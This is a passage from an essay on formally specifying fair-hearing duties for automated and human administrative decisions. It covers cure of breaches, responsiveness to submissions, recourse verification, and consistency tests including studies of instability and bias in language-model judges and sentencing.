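Separating the roles also does not prevent several kinds of bias. The second officer may earn a bonus for each benefit stopped, be feuding with the tenant, or distrust everyone who works for cash. Both officers may answer to a manager with a savings target, or rely on the same faulty payroll file. An agency can add rules for some of these, such as a register of financial interests, but prejudice against a group may show up only when someone compares many cases. In another respect, the formula is stricter than *Goldberg*, which allows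 some earlier involvement in a case and does not define "impartial".

### Breaches that can be cured

In Case B the agency stopped the benefit too early, on day 8. Suppose it notices the mistake on day 20, restores the benefit with back pay, sends a new notice and decides again on day 35. The notice formula is still false, because it uses "always" and a single improper stop violates it. But the law may treat a breach the agency has repaired differently from one it has ignored.

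A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that arises only when someone has broken another duty. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds one in Article 20 of the Act, which requires corrective action if a high-risk AI system does not meet certain mandatory requirements.

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argued that linear temporal logic, the kind used here, may be unsuitable for such norms. He invented a privacy act with three sections:

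1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it excuses the collection.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

A firm without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses the firm for collecting it, but the firm never had permission to collect personal information, so collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori asked about a dozen legal professionals, and all of them agreed.

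To translate the act, he wrote a prohibition as "always not". Logicians usually define a permission as the absence of a prohibition, and "not always not p" is equivalent to "eventually p", so he wrote permissions with "eventually". The act then becomes:

> N1: no order → (never personal, or personal and later destroyed)
>
> N2: order → eventually personal
>
> N3: never personal → never medical
>
> N4: eventually personal → eventually medical

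The firm's conduct is illegal, but the formulas classify it as compliant because it satisfies all four. Destroying the information satisfies N1. N2 does not apply without an order, and N3 does not apply because the firm collected personal information. N4 holds because the firm also collected medical information.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the fault lies in the translation. That someone may do a thing does not mean that they eventually will. They sorted all possible runs into three classes using the same logic:

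> compliant: always (order or (not personal and not medical))
>
> cured: eventually (personal and not order), and always ((personal and not order) → eventually destroyed), and always (medical → order)
>
> violating: eventually (not order and (medical or (personal and not eventually destroyed)))

Every run belongs to exactly one class, and the firm's run is a violation because it collected medical information without an order.

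This answers the claim that temporal logic cannot express the act. Governatori had conceded that he had shown only one formalisation to fail. He also objected in advance that checking runs is uninformative if people first work out which runs are legal and then derive the formulas from them. That goes too far, since the three formulas can classify a run that nobody considered when writing them. But the objection is partly right, because the third section of the act refers to "permission" to collect personal information, which Alechina and colleagues replaced with "order". The replacement is correct only while a court order is the sole source of permission. If the legislature later allowed collection with consent, somebody would have to find and change every formula that relied on the old rule.

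Dinesh, Joshi and colleagues (2008) had already worked on this problem for American blood banks in *Checking Traces for Regulatory Conformance*. One regulation requires a hepatitis B test for every donation, except as another regulation specifies, and the other exempts source plasma. Their extended temporal logic keeps the two rules separate and lets the first refer to the second. No run can violate a permission, which matters only as an exception to a duty. Merging the rules would allow a simpler logic, but the full testing rule has six exceptions with qualifications of their own, and a merged formula can become exponentially larger than the original rules. However, evaluating references between separate rules can take much more computation.

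It also helps to label each violation with the norm it breaches. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) describes earlier work in which this labelling was enough to handle certain paradoxes and contrary-to-duty obligations. In the privacy example, destroying the personal information would then remedy the breach of section 1 but not the breach of section 3. So temporal logic can express norms of this kind, but a specifier who expects the law to change should preserve the structure of the legal text, not only its consequences for each run.

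The cure needs a deadline too, as Alechina and colleagues note. With a plain "eventually", the firm could always claim that it was about to destroy the data. For the housing office, the rule might be:

> always (improper stop → within 30 days (benefit restored and case reheard))

Case B would then count as cured, since day 35 is 27 days after the improper stop. The law may not accept that cure, however. Missouri argued that hearings after a denial were enough, but Shepherd, relying on *Goldberg*, rejected this because people need food while they wait. An agency that pays subsistence benefits should therefore count cured cases separately from compliant ones, or it may come to treat the later hearing as a substitute for the earlier one.

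### The same duty in L4

L4 is a programming language for legal rules, and its developer, Legalese, designed it with broken rules in mind. Each rule names a party, an action and a deadline, followed by what happens next (HENCE) and what happens if things go wrong (LEST). The notice duty might look like this:

```
PARTY   Agency
MUST    `send notice`
WITHIN  5
HENCE   PARTY   Agency
        SHANT   `stop benefit`
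        WITHIN  14
        HENCE   `decide the case`
        LEST    `restore and rehear`
```

After sending the notice, the agency may not stop the benefit for 14 days. If it does, the LEST branch requires the cure. If it never sends the notice, the outcome is BREACH, the default for a missed MUST. This version gives the tenant the full 14 days even if she replies early.

In a simplified teaching example from Legalese's *Multi-Step Legal Processes*, a commissioner MUST assess an application within 28 days, but the branches for meeting and missing the deadline both end in FULFILLED, so missing it is not a breach. In Legalese's own table of defaults, those are the outcomes of a MAY. The same mistake in a real rulebook would turn a duty into an option, even though the word MUST still appeared in the text.

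This design also uses temporal logic to state properties that the rules, written in L4, should have, such as that no benefit stops without notice. A model checker then looks for counterexamples. Legalese gives the example of a relief scheme in which form C requires form B, form B requires form A, and form A requires form C. A checker can discover that nobody could ever obtain the relief. The checker would not have found the problem in Missouri from the rules alone, because they allowed an applicant to phone, have an interview and qualify within 30 days. To find it, someone would have had to add the telephone queue to the model.

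## Specifying that a hearing can change the decision

Suppose the housing agency buys a program that sends the notice, waits out the reply period and opens every submission on the day it arrives. A second program, which took no part in the investigation, then decides the case using only the payroll figure. The log satisfies every formula so far, but the tenant in Case A would lose her benefit even though the first program had opened her payslips. To rule out such a system, a specification must require responsiveness, meaning that the affected person's submission can change the decision.

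### A weak and a strong requirement

Computer security has a name for the opposite property. Under non-interference, one input never affects a given output. In the housing agency's new system, this holds between the submission and the decision:

> for all traces x and y: if x and y have the same file apart from the submission, they have the same decision

The weak form of responsiveness simply denies this:

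> for some traces x and y: x and y have the same file apart from the submission, but different decisions

One such pair is enough to prove the weak form. The agency's log will rarely contain such a pair, but a tester can rerun the software on Case A without the payslips and see whether the benefit stops.

Some very bad systems are responsive in this sense. One example is a program that stops the benefit of everyone who replies and continues the benefit of everyone who doesn't. Another is a program that has reacted to one letter in ten years. The strong form requires a way out for everyone who loses:

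> For every trace x that ends in "stop", there is a trace y that has the same file as x apart from the submission, has an admissible submission, and ends in "continue".

A submission is admissible if the procedure allows it, for example because it arrives on time, even if it is false. Suppose the tenant really earns 2,400 a month and the limit is 2,000. No honest submission would let her keep her benefit, but a payslip for 1,800 would, so the hearing could correct a mistake if there were one.

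A program can satisfy the strong form in name only, for instance by continuing the benefit whenever a letter contains the word "solicitor". An office can do the same by accepting only a letter from the employer, even when the employer has gone bankrupt. Whoever writes the specification therefore has to state which submissions should count, which requires judging what is relevant and what people can obtain.

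An agency can also violate the strong form without doing anything wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe two very similar loan applicants aged 17 and 18. The lender is right to accept only the older one because the younger lacks legal capacity. Savings or references would not help the 17-year-old. Proof that the lender had her age wrong would help, unless a certified birth certificate is already in the file. The specification needs an exception for absolute legal bars like this, provided the person had a chance to dispute the facts behind the bar. The legislature, not a programmer, should write the list of bars. Missouri's software in effect treated a missing interview as an absolute bar on day 30.

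Randomness makes both forms too easy to satisfy. Suppose a program ignores all letters and continues 30% of benefits at random. If a tester runs one file twice with different letters, the decisions will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), which seems to prove the weak form. The strong form is true as well, since everyone who lost could have been lucky. One remedy is to compare chances instead of single decisions:

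> for every file on which the system may decide "stop", some admissible submission raises the chance of "continue" to at least 95%

The random program fails this test because no letter changes its 30%. But somebody has to choose the 95%, and a tester needs many runs to estimate the chance for each letter. Another remedy is to use the same random numbers in both runs. This works well if the program draws one number per case, but less well for a language model, which usually draws a number for every word or part of a word it writes, so even an extra comma in the letter may change the result.

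### Knowing the case, and deciding only on the record

Even the strong form requires only that a suitable submission exists. The tenant also has to find it, so she must know the case against her before she replies. We can require this by replacing "notice" in the notice formula with "the tenant knows the ground and the evidence". Under the revised formula, the agency could not act on her silence until day 16, because it sent the payroll record on day 1.

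It matters where the word "knows" goes in such a requirement:

> the tenant knows that some submission would change the decision
>
> for some submission, the tenant knows that it would change the decision

Evidence might be able to change a decision even when the person affected cannot obtain it. Teachers in Houston could be fairly sure that proof of a calculation error would help them, but they had no way to find out whether there was an error or where.

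From 2011 to 2015 the Houston school district rated teachers partly with software from a private company, SAS, that compared the growth in their students' test scores with the state average. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston ISD*, from the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, describes how little the teachers could do to check their scores. SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which did not audit the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access than any teacher and still could not reproduce the scores. The district admitted that mistakes could happen but would not promptly correct one, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change every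 other teacher's score.

Texas law gave these teachers the formal elements of a full hearing: a representative, a hearing examiner, cross-examination of witnesses and oral argument before the school board. The court still refused to rule for the district on their due process claim. It applied a rule that teachers must learn the cause of their dismissal in enough detail to show any error. It also relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have the samples retested. The court thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, because an independent laboratory can retest a urine sample if it still exists, but nobody could verify a teacher's score without SAS's secrets.

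This was not a final judgment, and the court rejected the teachers' other claims, including that using the scores was irrational. The case was settled. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on such scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

The duty in *Goldberg* to decide only on the legal rules and the evidence at the hearing is itself a form of non-interference:

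> for all traces x and y under the same legal rules: if x and y have the same disclosed evidence and the same submissions, they have the same decision

So a fair hearing requires that the submission can affect the decision and that nothing outside the record can. A rumour about the tenant's cousin, a random draw and a software update between two cases are all outside the record. The Houston scores also broke this rule, since an error in one teacher's data could change the scores of colleagues who had no access to that data.

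### Prakken's model of adjudication

The formulas so far treat the hearing as a single exchange. *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues* (Prakken, 2008) gives rules for a whole dispute before a judge. In the argumentation phase, the plaintiff and the defendant make claims, ask for reasons, give arguments, and concede or retract. After each side's turn, the judge may rule a move inadmissible or decide who must produce evidence on a disputed point, and neither side can challenge these rulings. The turn then passes to whoever is losing. When the judge closes this phase, the decision phase begins, and only the judge may speak.

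A computer can work out who is ahead at any point. A move stands if the other side has conceded it or if every attack on it has fallen, and it falls if an attack on it stands. The plaintiff is ahead as long as the opening claim stands.

In Prakken's main example, a seller claims 500 euros from a buyer, who admits receiving the goods and not paying but denies that there was a valid contract.

1. The seller produces a signed document. The buyer disputes the signature, and the judge rules that the seller must prove it.
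2. The seller points to three similar signatures by the buyer. The buyer points to one that looks different.
3. The buyer also claims to have been insane at the time and produces a court document that says so. The seller disputes the document, but because it looks official, the judge rules that the seller must prove it is not genuine.
4. The seller offers a laboratory report that the document is a forgery. The judge excludes the report because it arrived too late.
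5. The seller argues that the buyer looked normal throughout, so the seller could not have known about the insanity.

The judge now closes the argument and accepts the seller's evidence on the signature, so the seller is winning. But the judge adds that looking normal is not enough, because the seller might have learned of the insanity by checking the court's register. This defeats the opening claim, and the buyer wins.

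Prakken's rules guard against ignored submissions. If the judge does not answer an argument, it keeps whatever force it had, so the judge can defeat it only by putting an objection on the record. Under such a rule, the unopened payslips in Case C would have counted in the tenant's favour. A judge could still satisfy the rule in form but not in substance by answering every argument with "not convincing".

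The rules do not protect the parties from surprise, however. Nobody mentioned the register until neither side could reply. If the seller had in fact checked it and found nothing, it was too late to say so. A specifier could require the judge to put every new ground to the parties first:

> always (decision on ground g → once before ((reply on g or period over) and once before (judge raises g)))

Defining "new" is difficult. Formally, the judge only found that one of the seller's arguments did not support its conclusion, which is an ordinary part of judging. But the judge based this finding on a claim about what the seller could have done, and the seller might have had a good answer to that claim. If judges had to announce every assessment of an argument in advance, hearings could go on indefinitely, so someone has to decide which assessments the parties need a chance to answer.

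### Searching for a way out

To test the strong form, someone has to search through what a person might submit. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, developed a search of this kind for a related question: can a rejected applicant do anything to get accepted? They call the test recourse verification. It describes each person by a list of features, together with the changes that are possible. For example, age can only go up, and someone whose account history grows by two years also becomes two years older. The profiles that a person can get to form the reachable set, which the algorithm builds as follows:

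1. Put the person's present profile in the set.
2. Find the smallest possible change that the search has not yet used, and add the resulting profile.
3. Repeat until no possible change is left.

A program then runs the model on every profile in the set. The answer is Yes if the model accepts at least one and No if it rejects them all. A No proves that the person cannot get accepted by any of the listed changes. If the search stopped early and found only rejections, the method gives no answer. Reachable sets grow quickly with the number of features, so the algorithm splits the features into groups that can change independently and handles each group separately.

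In a small example from the paper, a lender knows only whether applicants have applied before and whether they are 60 or over. Both features can change from no to yes but never back. Of the 42 people with a yes for both, 27 did not repay and 15 did, while in every other group most people repaid. The most accurate model therefore rejects exactly those 42. Their reachable set contains only their present profile, so none of them can ever get a loan, including the 15 who would have repaid.

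Kothari and colleagues then tested three common model types on three consumer-finance datasets. The table shows the share of rejected people who had no way to get accepted.

| Data | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit (5,842 people) | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit (1,000 people) | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Credit (120,268 people) | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

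On the home-equity data, XGBoost and the random forest were about equally accurate, so a lender could choose XGBoost and leave fewer people with no way to change the decision, while losing almost no accuracy. No model type was best on all three datasets, so it makes sense to run the test on each model.

Less careful searches can hide the problem. A method that enforced only simple limits on single features seemed to find achievable changes that would reverse the decision for about 99% of the people whom logistic regression rejected on the home-equity data, although no such changes existed for 22.2%. Another popular method recommended impossible changes to 42.1% of those whom XGBoost rejected. Someone who followed such advice could spend years on a plan that could not work.

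The housing agency could adapt the method by listing what a tenant can submit, such as a corrected payroll figure or the end date of a job, instead of what she can do. A No would then identify a file in which no listed submission would change the decision. A Yes is weaker evidence. Kothari and colleagues recommend using limits that apply to everyone to detect harm but not to certify that a model is safe, since individuals face further limits of their own. The tenant with the bankrupt employer might get a Yes because of a document that she cannot obtain. If tenants write letters in their own words, nobody can list all the possible letters, so the method can find one that changes the decision but can never prove that none exists.

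A No can also be desirable. In content moderation, Kothari and colleagues want predictions to stay fixed so that malicious users cannot evade detection by changing superficial features.

### Challenging a decision already made

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, includes a right to contest certain automated decisions. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) ask what information people need to contest a decision. They distinguish recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contestability, which aims to change a past one. If an employer tells a rejected applicant that one more internship would have led to an interview, she knows what to do before she applies again. But contestability requires a basis for demanding that the employer revoke the rejection, and this explanation gives her none. Similarly, telling a tenant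 that her benefit would continue if she earned 400 less is little help when her complaint is that she already earns 400 less than the figure used in the decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues rank challenges by how strong a reason they give for reversing a decision. For a rejected loan applicant, the levels are, from strongest to weakest:

| Level | What the applicant shows | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
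| Normative | She would in fact repay | Further facts that overrule the decision |
| Epistemic | Her true data do not justify rejection at the risk the lender accepts | Errors in her data, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestable | The model decides wrongly on some similar profile | Counterfactual explanations, Anchors |
| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's estimate is wrong for some similar profile | LIME |

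The last two rows contain the common methods for explaining a model. A counterfactual explanation describes a similar profile that would get a different decision. Anchors lists features that almost determine the decision for similar profiles, and LIME estimates whether each feature raises or lowers the score for such profiles. Freiesleben and colleagues proved that these methods can reveal an error among profiles similar to the applicant's but do not establish an error in her own case. Suppose a counterfactual shows that someone almost identical to her would have got the loan. If the two should get the same decision, the model is wrong about one of them, but that may be the other person. The counterfactual is still a reason to review her case, which may be all that a person asking for a hearing wants at first.

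The evidence in the top two rows looks more like what people bring to hearings. The payslips in Case A correct an error in the data. Overruling evidence might show that 600 of the tenant's 2,400 was a refund of travel costs, which the software has no field for. A test of responsiveness that varies only the existing fields would miss such evidence, so the agency needs some way to receive facts that its software cannot represent.

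Disagreement among models seems a less convincing ground for reversal. Suppose a lender trains 100 equally good models that differ only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and 35 of them would accept the rejected applicant. At least 35 of the models must be wrong about her, which is a good reason to have a person examine the case. But the wrong ones may be the 35 that would accept her, so the disagreement doesn't show which way that person should decide.

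Both papers suggest letting people test a limited number of changed inputs on the model. This could help them learn which submission would succeed, not merely that one exists. It would have been less useful in Houston, where checking a score also required data on other teachers' students.

### Officers who defer to the computer

Even the right evidence will not change a decision if the hearing officer trusts the computer more. Citron described benefit systems in Colorado, California and Texas that made vast numbers of incorrect decisions even though eligibility workers reviewed and finalised them. The likely cause was automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of looking for information that contradicts it. Studies had found that people rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction. Citron inferred that hearing officers probably have the same bias,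 which is plausible, but the studies did not test them. The law would not disqualify an officer for this bias, because courts mostly look for a personal connection or a financial interest.

The Houston district argued that its scores were only one factor and that a hearing officer could disregard them. The court did not find it credible that any officer would feel free to do so, given the district's targets for removing low-scoring teachers.

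Officers may also be unable to judge an objection because nobody can explain the calculation. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes an Arkansas program that cut an amputee's home care because he had no "foot problems". Agency officials admitted they did not know how the system worked.

Citron proposed that hearing officers should explain how far they relied on the computer, since research on other operators found that having to explain this reduces the bias. Citron also wanted courts to reconsider how they weigh the cost of expert evidence about software. Under the three factors in *Mathews*, an expert would probably look too expensive for one tenant's hearing, but correcting the code also helps everyone whose case comes later. An expert who charges $50,000 and finds a mistake that would have affected 5,000 people costs $10 per person. An agency could measure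 deference directly by giving officers the same files with opposite computer recommendations and comparing their decisions.

### What "meaningful" adds

In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court required a chance to be heard "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner". Rules about order and deadlines cover much of "a meaningful time". Responsiveness covers part of "a meaningful manner", but it does not require the decision to change for the reason the person gave. Suppose a tenant argues that her lodger is not part of her household, and the officer continues the benefit because her letter is polite. Her submission has changed the decision, but nobody has considered her argument. A specifier could rule out politeness, then length and handwriting, but no such list would be complete. A general rule that only relevant things may affect the decision would cover them all, but applying it would again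 take judgment.

Being heard also matters to people who lose. In *Power, Process, and Automated Decision-Making*, Waldman (2019) cites the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that people are more willing to accept an authority's decisions if they had a chance to speak. But Waldman warns that companies will turn procedures to their own ends, and wants independent tests of whether systems respect values such as equality. An agency could make people feel heard by hiring friendly officers who have no power to change decisions. The strong form of responsiveness would rule that out, but it would still allow an officer to treat tenants with contempt as long as he read their payslips correctly.

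A meaningful hearing must also be open to arguments that nobody expected, but to test the strong form, somebody has to describe the possible submissions beforehand. A tenant might make an argument that the test left out, such as that the agency's rule about lodgers conflicts with a newer statute. A good officer can still recognise this as a reason to decide differently.

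## Specifying consistency between cases

Suppose one officer accepts the argument that the rule about lodgers conflicts with a newer statute, and a week later a colleague rejects the same argument from another tenant. Both officers listened, and each tenant's submission could have changed the decision. The second tenant can still complain that the agency treated her differently from someone in the same position. Consistency, the duty to treat like cases alike, covers at least four requirements, and a system can meet some of them while breaking others:

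- If two records are the same, the decisions are the same.
- If two records are similar, the decisions are similar.
- Certain listed facts, such as the tenant's surname, make no difference.
- New decisions agree with earlier ones.

### The same record

> for all traces x and y: if x and y have the same record, they have the same decision

The duty to decide only on the record has the same form. Two tenants almost never have identical records, so a tester has to run the software twice on one tenant's file.

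Suppose the software draws random numbers and stops the benefit in 90% of runs on a certain file. Two runs agree if both stop the benefit or both continue it:

> 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Two runs on the same file therefore give conflicting results 18% of the time, so a tester who runs the file only twice has an 82% chance of missing the problem.

A common remedy is to run the program several times and take a majority vote. The table shows what happens with 11 runs.

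| Chance that one run stops the benefit | Two single runs agree | Chance that the vote stops the benefit | Two votes agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 99.97% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 52% | 75% | 63% |
| 55% | 50.5% | 63% | 54% |

In the first row, voting makes the program look almost perfectly stable but does not improve the decision. If this tenant is entitled to her benefit, her chance of keeping it is one in ten with a single run and about one in 3,400 with the vote. Voting can also enlarge a bias. Suppose that, on otherwise identical files, the program stops the benefit in 60% of runs for tenants with foreign surnames and in 40% for everyone else. The gap is 20 percentage points with single runs and 51 with a vote of 11. An agency that uses voting should at least log the vote count so that an officer can review the cases decided six to five, although the count will not reveal a bias that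 nearly all the runs share.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured this kind of instability in two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each model judged which of two answers to a question was better, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 86% of the runs gave the model's most common verdict on that question. Two runs agree less often than that. If every question had an 86% majority, they would agree only about three times in four. The real rate is probably higher because the instability was uneven: each model had at least eight questions on which it never changed its verdict, and eight on which more than a fifth of the runs differed from its most common verdict. The two models' majority verdicts matched on 76% of the questions.

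On average, a vote of 11 runs was enough to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning still changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. GPT-4o-mini also favoured whichever answer came first on 21 of the 29 questions. Voting preserves this preference if the answers appear in the same order in every run, but shuffling them each time mostly cancels it out.

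Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality, so the models would probably be more consistent on easier comparisons. Both models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The main experiment took only 8,700 model calls, so an agency could run a similar test on its own files with the model it plans to use.

### Similar records

Tenants whose records differ slightly can also expect similar treatment. The best-known formula for this comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*:

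> for all people x and y: D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) gives the chance of each possible decision for person x, and D measures how far apart two sets of chances are. If the only decisions are "stop" and "continue", D is the difference between the two chances of "stop". The distance d(x, y) measures how different x and y are for the purpose of this decision, from 0 (no difference) to 1. If two tenants are at distance 0.05, their chances of losing the benefit may differ by at most five percentage points.

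The program that stops the benefit in 90% of runs can satisfy this condition, because the condition concerns chances. Two tenants with the same record both face a 90% chance of losing the benefit, so the difference is zero, even though 18% of such pairs receive different decisions.

The condition also fits badly with a fixed income limit. If the limit is 2,000 a month, a tenant who earns 1,995 is certain to keep her benefit and one who earns 2,005 is certain to lose it. Their chances differ by 1, so the rule satisfies the condition only if these two tenants are at the greatest possible distance. If they count as nearly alike, the chance of losing the benefit has to rise gradually, say from zero at 1,900 to 100% at 2,100. But then two tenants who both earn 2,000 each have a 50% chance of losing it, and half of such pairs receive different decisions. A taper, which takes away a little benefit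 for each extra unit of income, avoids this problem. It requires a distance between decisions as well as between people, so that a benefit of 300 a month counts as close to one of 299. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) describes this general version of the condition.

Taking a majority vote over several runs can also break the condition. Two tenants at distance 0.2 may have chances that are 20 points apart, but a vote over 11 runs can widen that gap to 51 points. Dwork and colleagues point out that processing the outcome of a single run cannot break the condition, but a vote combines the outcomes of many runs.

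A program that stops everyone's benefit satisfies the condition under any distance measure. Dwork and colleagues therefore use the condition as a constraint. The decision-maker picks the system with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy it, and a standard optimisation method can find that system efficiently.

Choosing the distance is the hard part. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives an example in which an employer compares job applicants partly by the difference in their experience, divided by the largest such difference in the data. If the largest difference is 8 years, two applicants whose experience differs by 4 years score 0.5. If a much older person applies and the largest difference becomes 40 years, the same two applicants score 0.1, and the employer must treat them more alike although nothing about them has changed.

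According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), cases that are similar in one context may not be similar in another, so the people who set the policy must define the distance between cases for each context. Dwork and colleagues want this distance to be public and open to revision, and expect that it will typically be imposed by a regulator or proposed by a civil rights organisation. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) describes attempts to learn the distance from a panel of ethical experts who compare pairs of candidates, which makes the work easier but still requires someone to choose the panel.

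### Matched cases before different judges

Researchers can also use a distance between cases to test human decision-makers, who seldom see the same file twice. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions in which 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, chose between releasing people on a personal bond and requiring a secured bond with a cash amount. For each sampled case, they picked a similar case decided by the same magistrate and a similar one decided by another. Their distance gave the most weight to features such as the type of offence and the defendant's age. Similar cases ended the same way 76% of the time before the same magistrate and about 55% of the time before different magistrates, with a peak of roughly 60% for different magistrates.

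Manchanda and colleagues call 55% close to random guessing, which I think is misleading. The magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, and two people who each refused that share at random would agree 71% of the time. The right baseline depends on how often each magistrate refused and on how the study drew its pairs. By the same arithmetic as in the housing example, a magistrate who refused 90% of defendants at random would agree with himself on 82% of pairs, so a score of 76% doesn't prove careful judging. The gap between 55% and 76% is more informative, since both figures start from the same sampled cases.

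The matched cases differed, and the database omitted things that the magistrates knew. Before comparing cases, Manchanda and colleagues removed about 18% of them because no simple model of the magistrate could predict the decision. They read 100 of these, and every one involved a form error, information from outside the county, or a detail with no field in the database. In one pair, both defendants faced the same class of family assault charge, but one assault was much more violent, and only the defendant in the less violent case got a personal bond. A program that used only the database would have treated the two alike. Binns discusses the idea that justice requires assessing each person individually, and notes that even a model that satisfies the distance condition generalises across everyone with the same features.

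Most magistrates did follow a pattern. After the removals, a short decision tree for each magistrate reproduced at least 85% of his decisions in 17 of the 21 cases, but the trees differed. The trees for two of the magistrates predicted different decisions for 94% of defendants aged 24 or younger. Each of these magistrates might pass a test of consistency across his own decisions while the court as a whole failed. "For all traces x and y" must therefore range over all the agency's cases, including pairs of cases decided by different officers.

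### Facts that should make no difference

Some likenesses are easier to agree on. Most people would accept that a tenant's surname should not affect her benefit, even if they disagree about what a household is. An agency can list such facts and require:

> for all traces x and y: if x and y have the same record apart from the listed facts, they have the same decision

A tester can change the surname in a file and run the program again. The agency can satisfy the formula by deleting the surname before the program reads the file. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* calls this approach fairness through unawareness and describes it as too permissive, because other facts, such as a postcode, can correlate closely with ethnicity.

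A stricter requirement, counterfactual fairness, compares the tenant with the person she would have been if the listed fact had been different. If she had belonged to another ethnic group, she might have lived in another district, so a program that relies on postcodes could fail this test. Unlike changing a word in a file, applying the test requires a causal model of how ethnicity affects where people live, which others may dispute.

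In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran the simpler test on a large scale. They started from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and altered facts that should not affect the sentence, covering 65 features such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial. Sixteen language models then proposed sentences. With the randomness setting at zero, 15 of them changed their output in over 15% of the documents on average. Some of this may be instability, because a model's output can vary at that setting even on identical input.

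To separate bias from instability, Hu and colleagues looked for changes that were consistently in one direction. They tested 96 altered values for each model. At their looser threshold, chance alone would produce about ten apparent biases per model, and 14 of the 15 models had significantly more. Where a defendant's sex mattered, women generally got shorter sentences, and where rural registration mattered, sentences tended to be longer. Earlier research had found both patterns in human courts.

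Models with more random output showed fewer significant biases, probably because the noise hid them. An agency could therefore improve its score on a bias test by making its software more erratic.

Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason before answering. Within the sample, neither newer models nor a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were significantly less biased, but later models may behave differently. The sentences the models proposed differed from the real ones by more than five years on average, so these models were far from fit for sentencing, however consistent they were.

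The test depends on what the law treats as irrelevant. A defendant's occupation usually shouldn't affect the sentence, but it may matter if he took bribes as an official, so Hu and colleagues excluded such crimes when they varied occupation. A specification needs similar exceptions. A tenant's age is irrelevant to most questions about her income, but it matters if the law counts a student's wages differently below the age of 21.

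### Earlier decisions

Lawyers expect an agency to follow its own earlier decisions and those of the courts above it. The philosopher John Horty turned this into a formal test. He describes each case by its factors, which are relevant facts that favour one side. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) presents his reason model, in which a precedent consists of the factors present, the outcome and a reason. The reason is a set of factors favouring the winning side that the judge considered sufficient to outweigh all the factors favouring the other side.

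Suppose the housing agency must decide whether a tenant and her lodger form one household, and has already decided Case E.

| | Factors for one household | Factors for separate households | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case E | joint bank account, shared kitchen | lodger agreement, separate food | one household | joint bank account |
| Case F | joint bank account | lodger agreement | still open | |

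In Case E, the agency ranked a joint account above a lodger agreement and separate food combined. In Case F, the account has only the agreement against it. An officer who decided that these were separate households would have to rank the agreement above the account, which contradicts Case E. The requirement is:

> A new decision is allowed only if no set of factors ends up ranked both above and below another set.

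Horty's other version, the result model, does not use the reasons. A precedent binds only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won, meaning that it has every factor that favoured that side in the precedent and no new factor against it. Case F lacks the shared kitchen, so Case E does not bind, and the officer could decide either way. In the reason model, the reason stated in Case E settles Case F.

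An officer can nominally satisfy this requirement by always finding a new factor. If the lodger in Case F moved in last month, the officer may hold that the agreement and the recent arrival together outweigh the account, because Case E did not involve a recent arrival. Lawyers call this distinguishing a precedent, and it is often right. But if officers can add factors whenever they like, no precedent binds them, so somebody has to approve additions to the list. Each factor is also either present or absent, so someone must decide, for example, whether an account that two people use only for the electricity bill counts as a joint account.

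Both models assume that past decisions do not conflict, which is optimistic for any large agency. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, illustrate the problem with disputes over trade secrets. In the first case, the owner had protected the secret but had also told outsiders about it, and the product could be reverse-engineered. The owner won. In the second, the owner had protected the secret, the defendant had obtained it by deception, and the product could again be reverse-engineered. This owner had a stronger case but lost. A third case has all four factors. It is at least as strong for the owner as the first case and at least as strong for the defendant as the second, so the two precedents require opposite decisions.

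Di Florio and colleagues resolve such conflicts by adding courts and dates to the logic. A precedent can bind only if it is earlier, comes from a court with authority over the present one, and has not since been overruled by a court with the power to do so. If the highest court decided both trade-secret cases and is free to depart from its own decisions, the later one prevails. If a lower court decided the later case, the earlier one prevails because the lower court had no power to overrule it. Decisions from the same day or week can count as simultaneous, because a court can't follow a ruling that hasn't been published yet. An agency that decides hundreds of cases a day would need such a rule. The logic is theoretical so far, and it does not define what makes one case relevant to another.

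### Is consistency an empty requirement?

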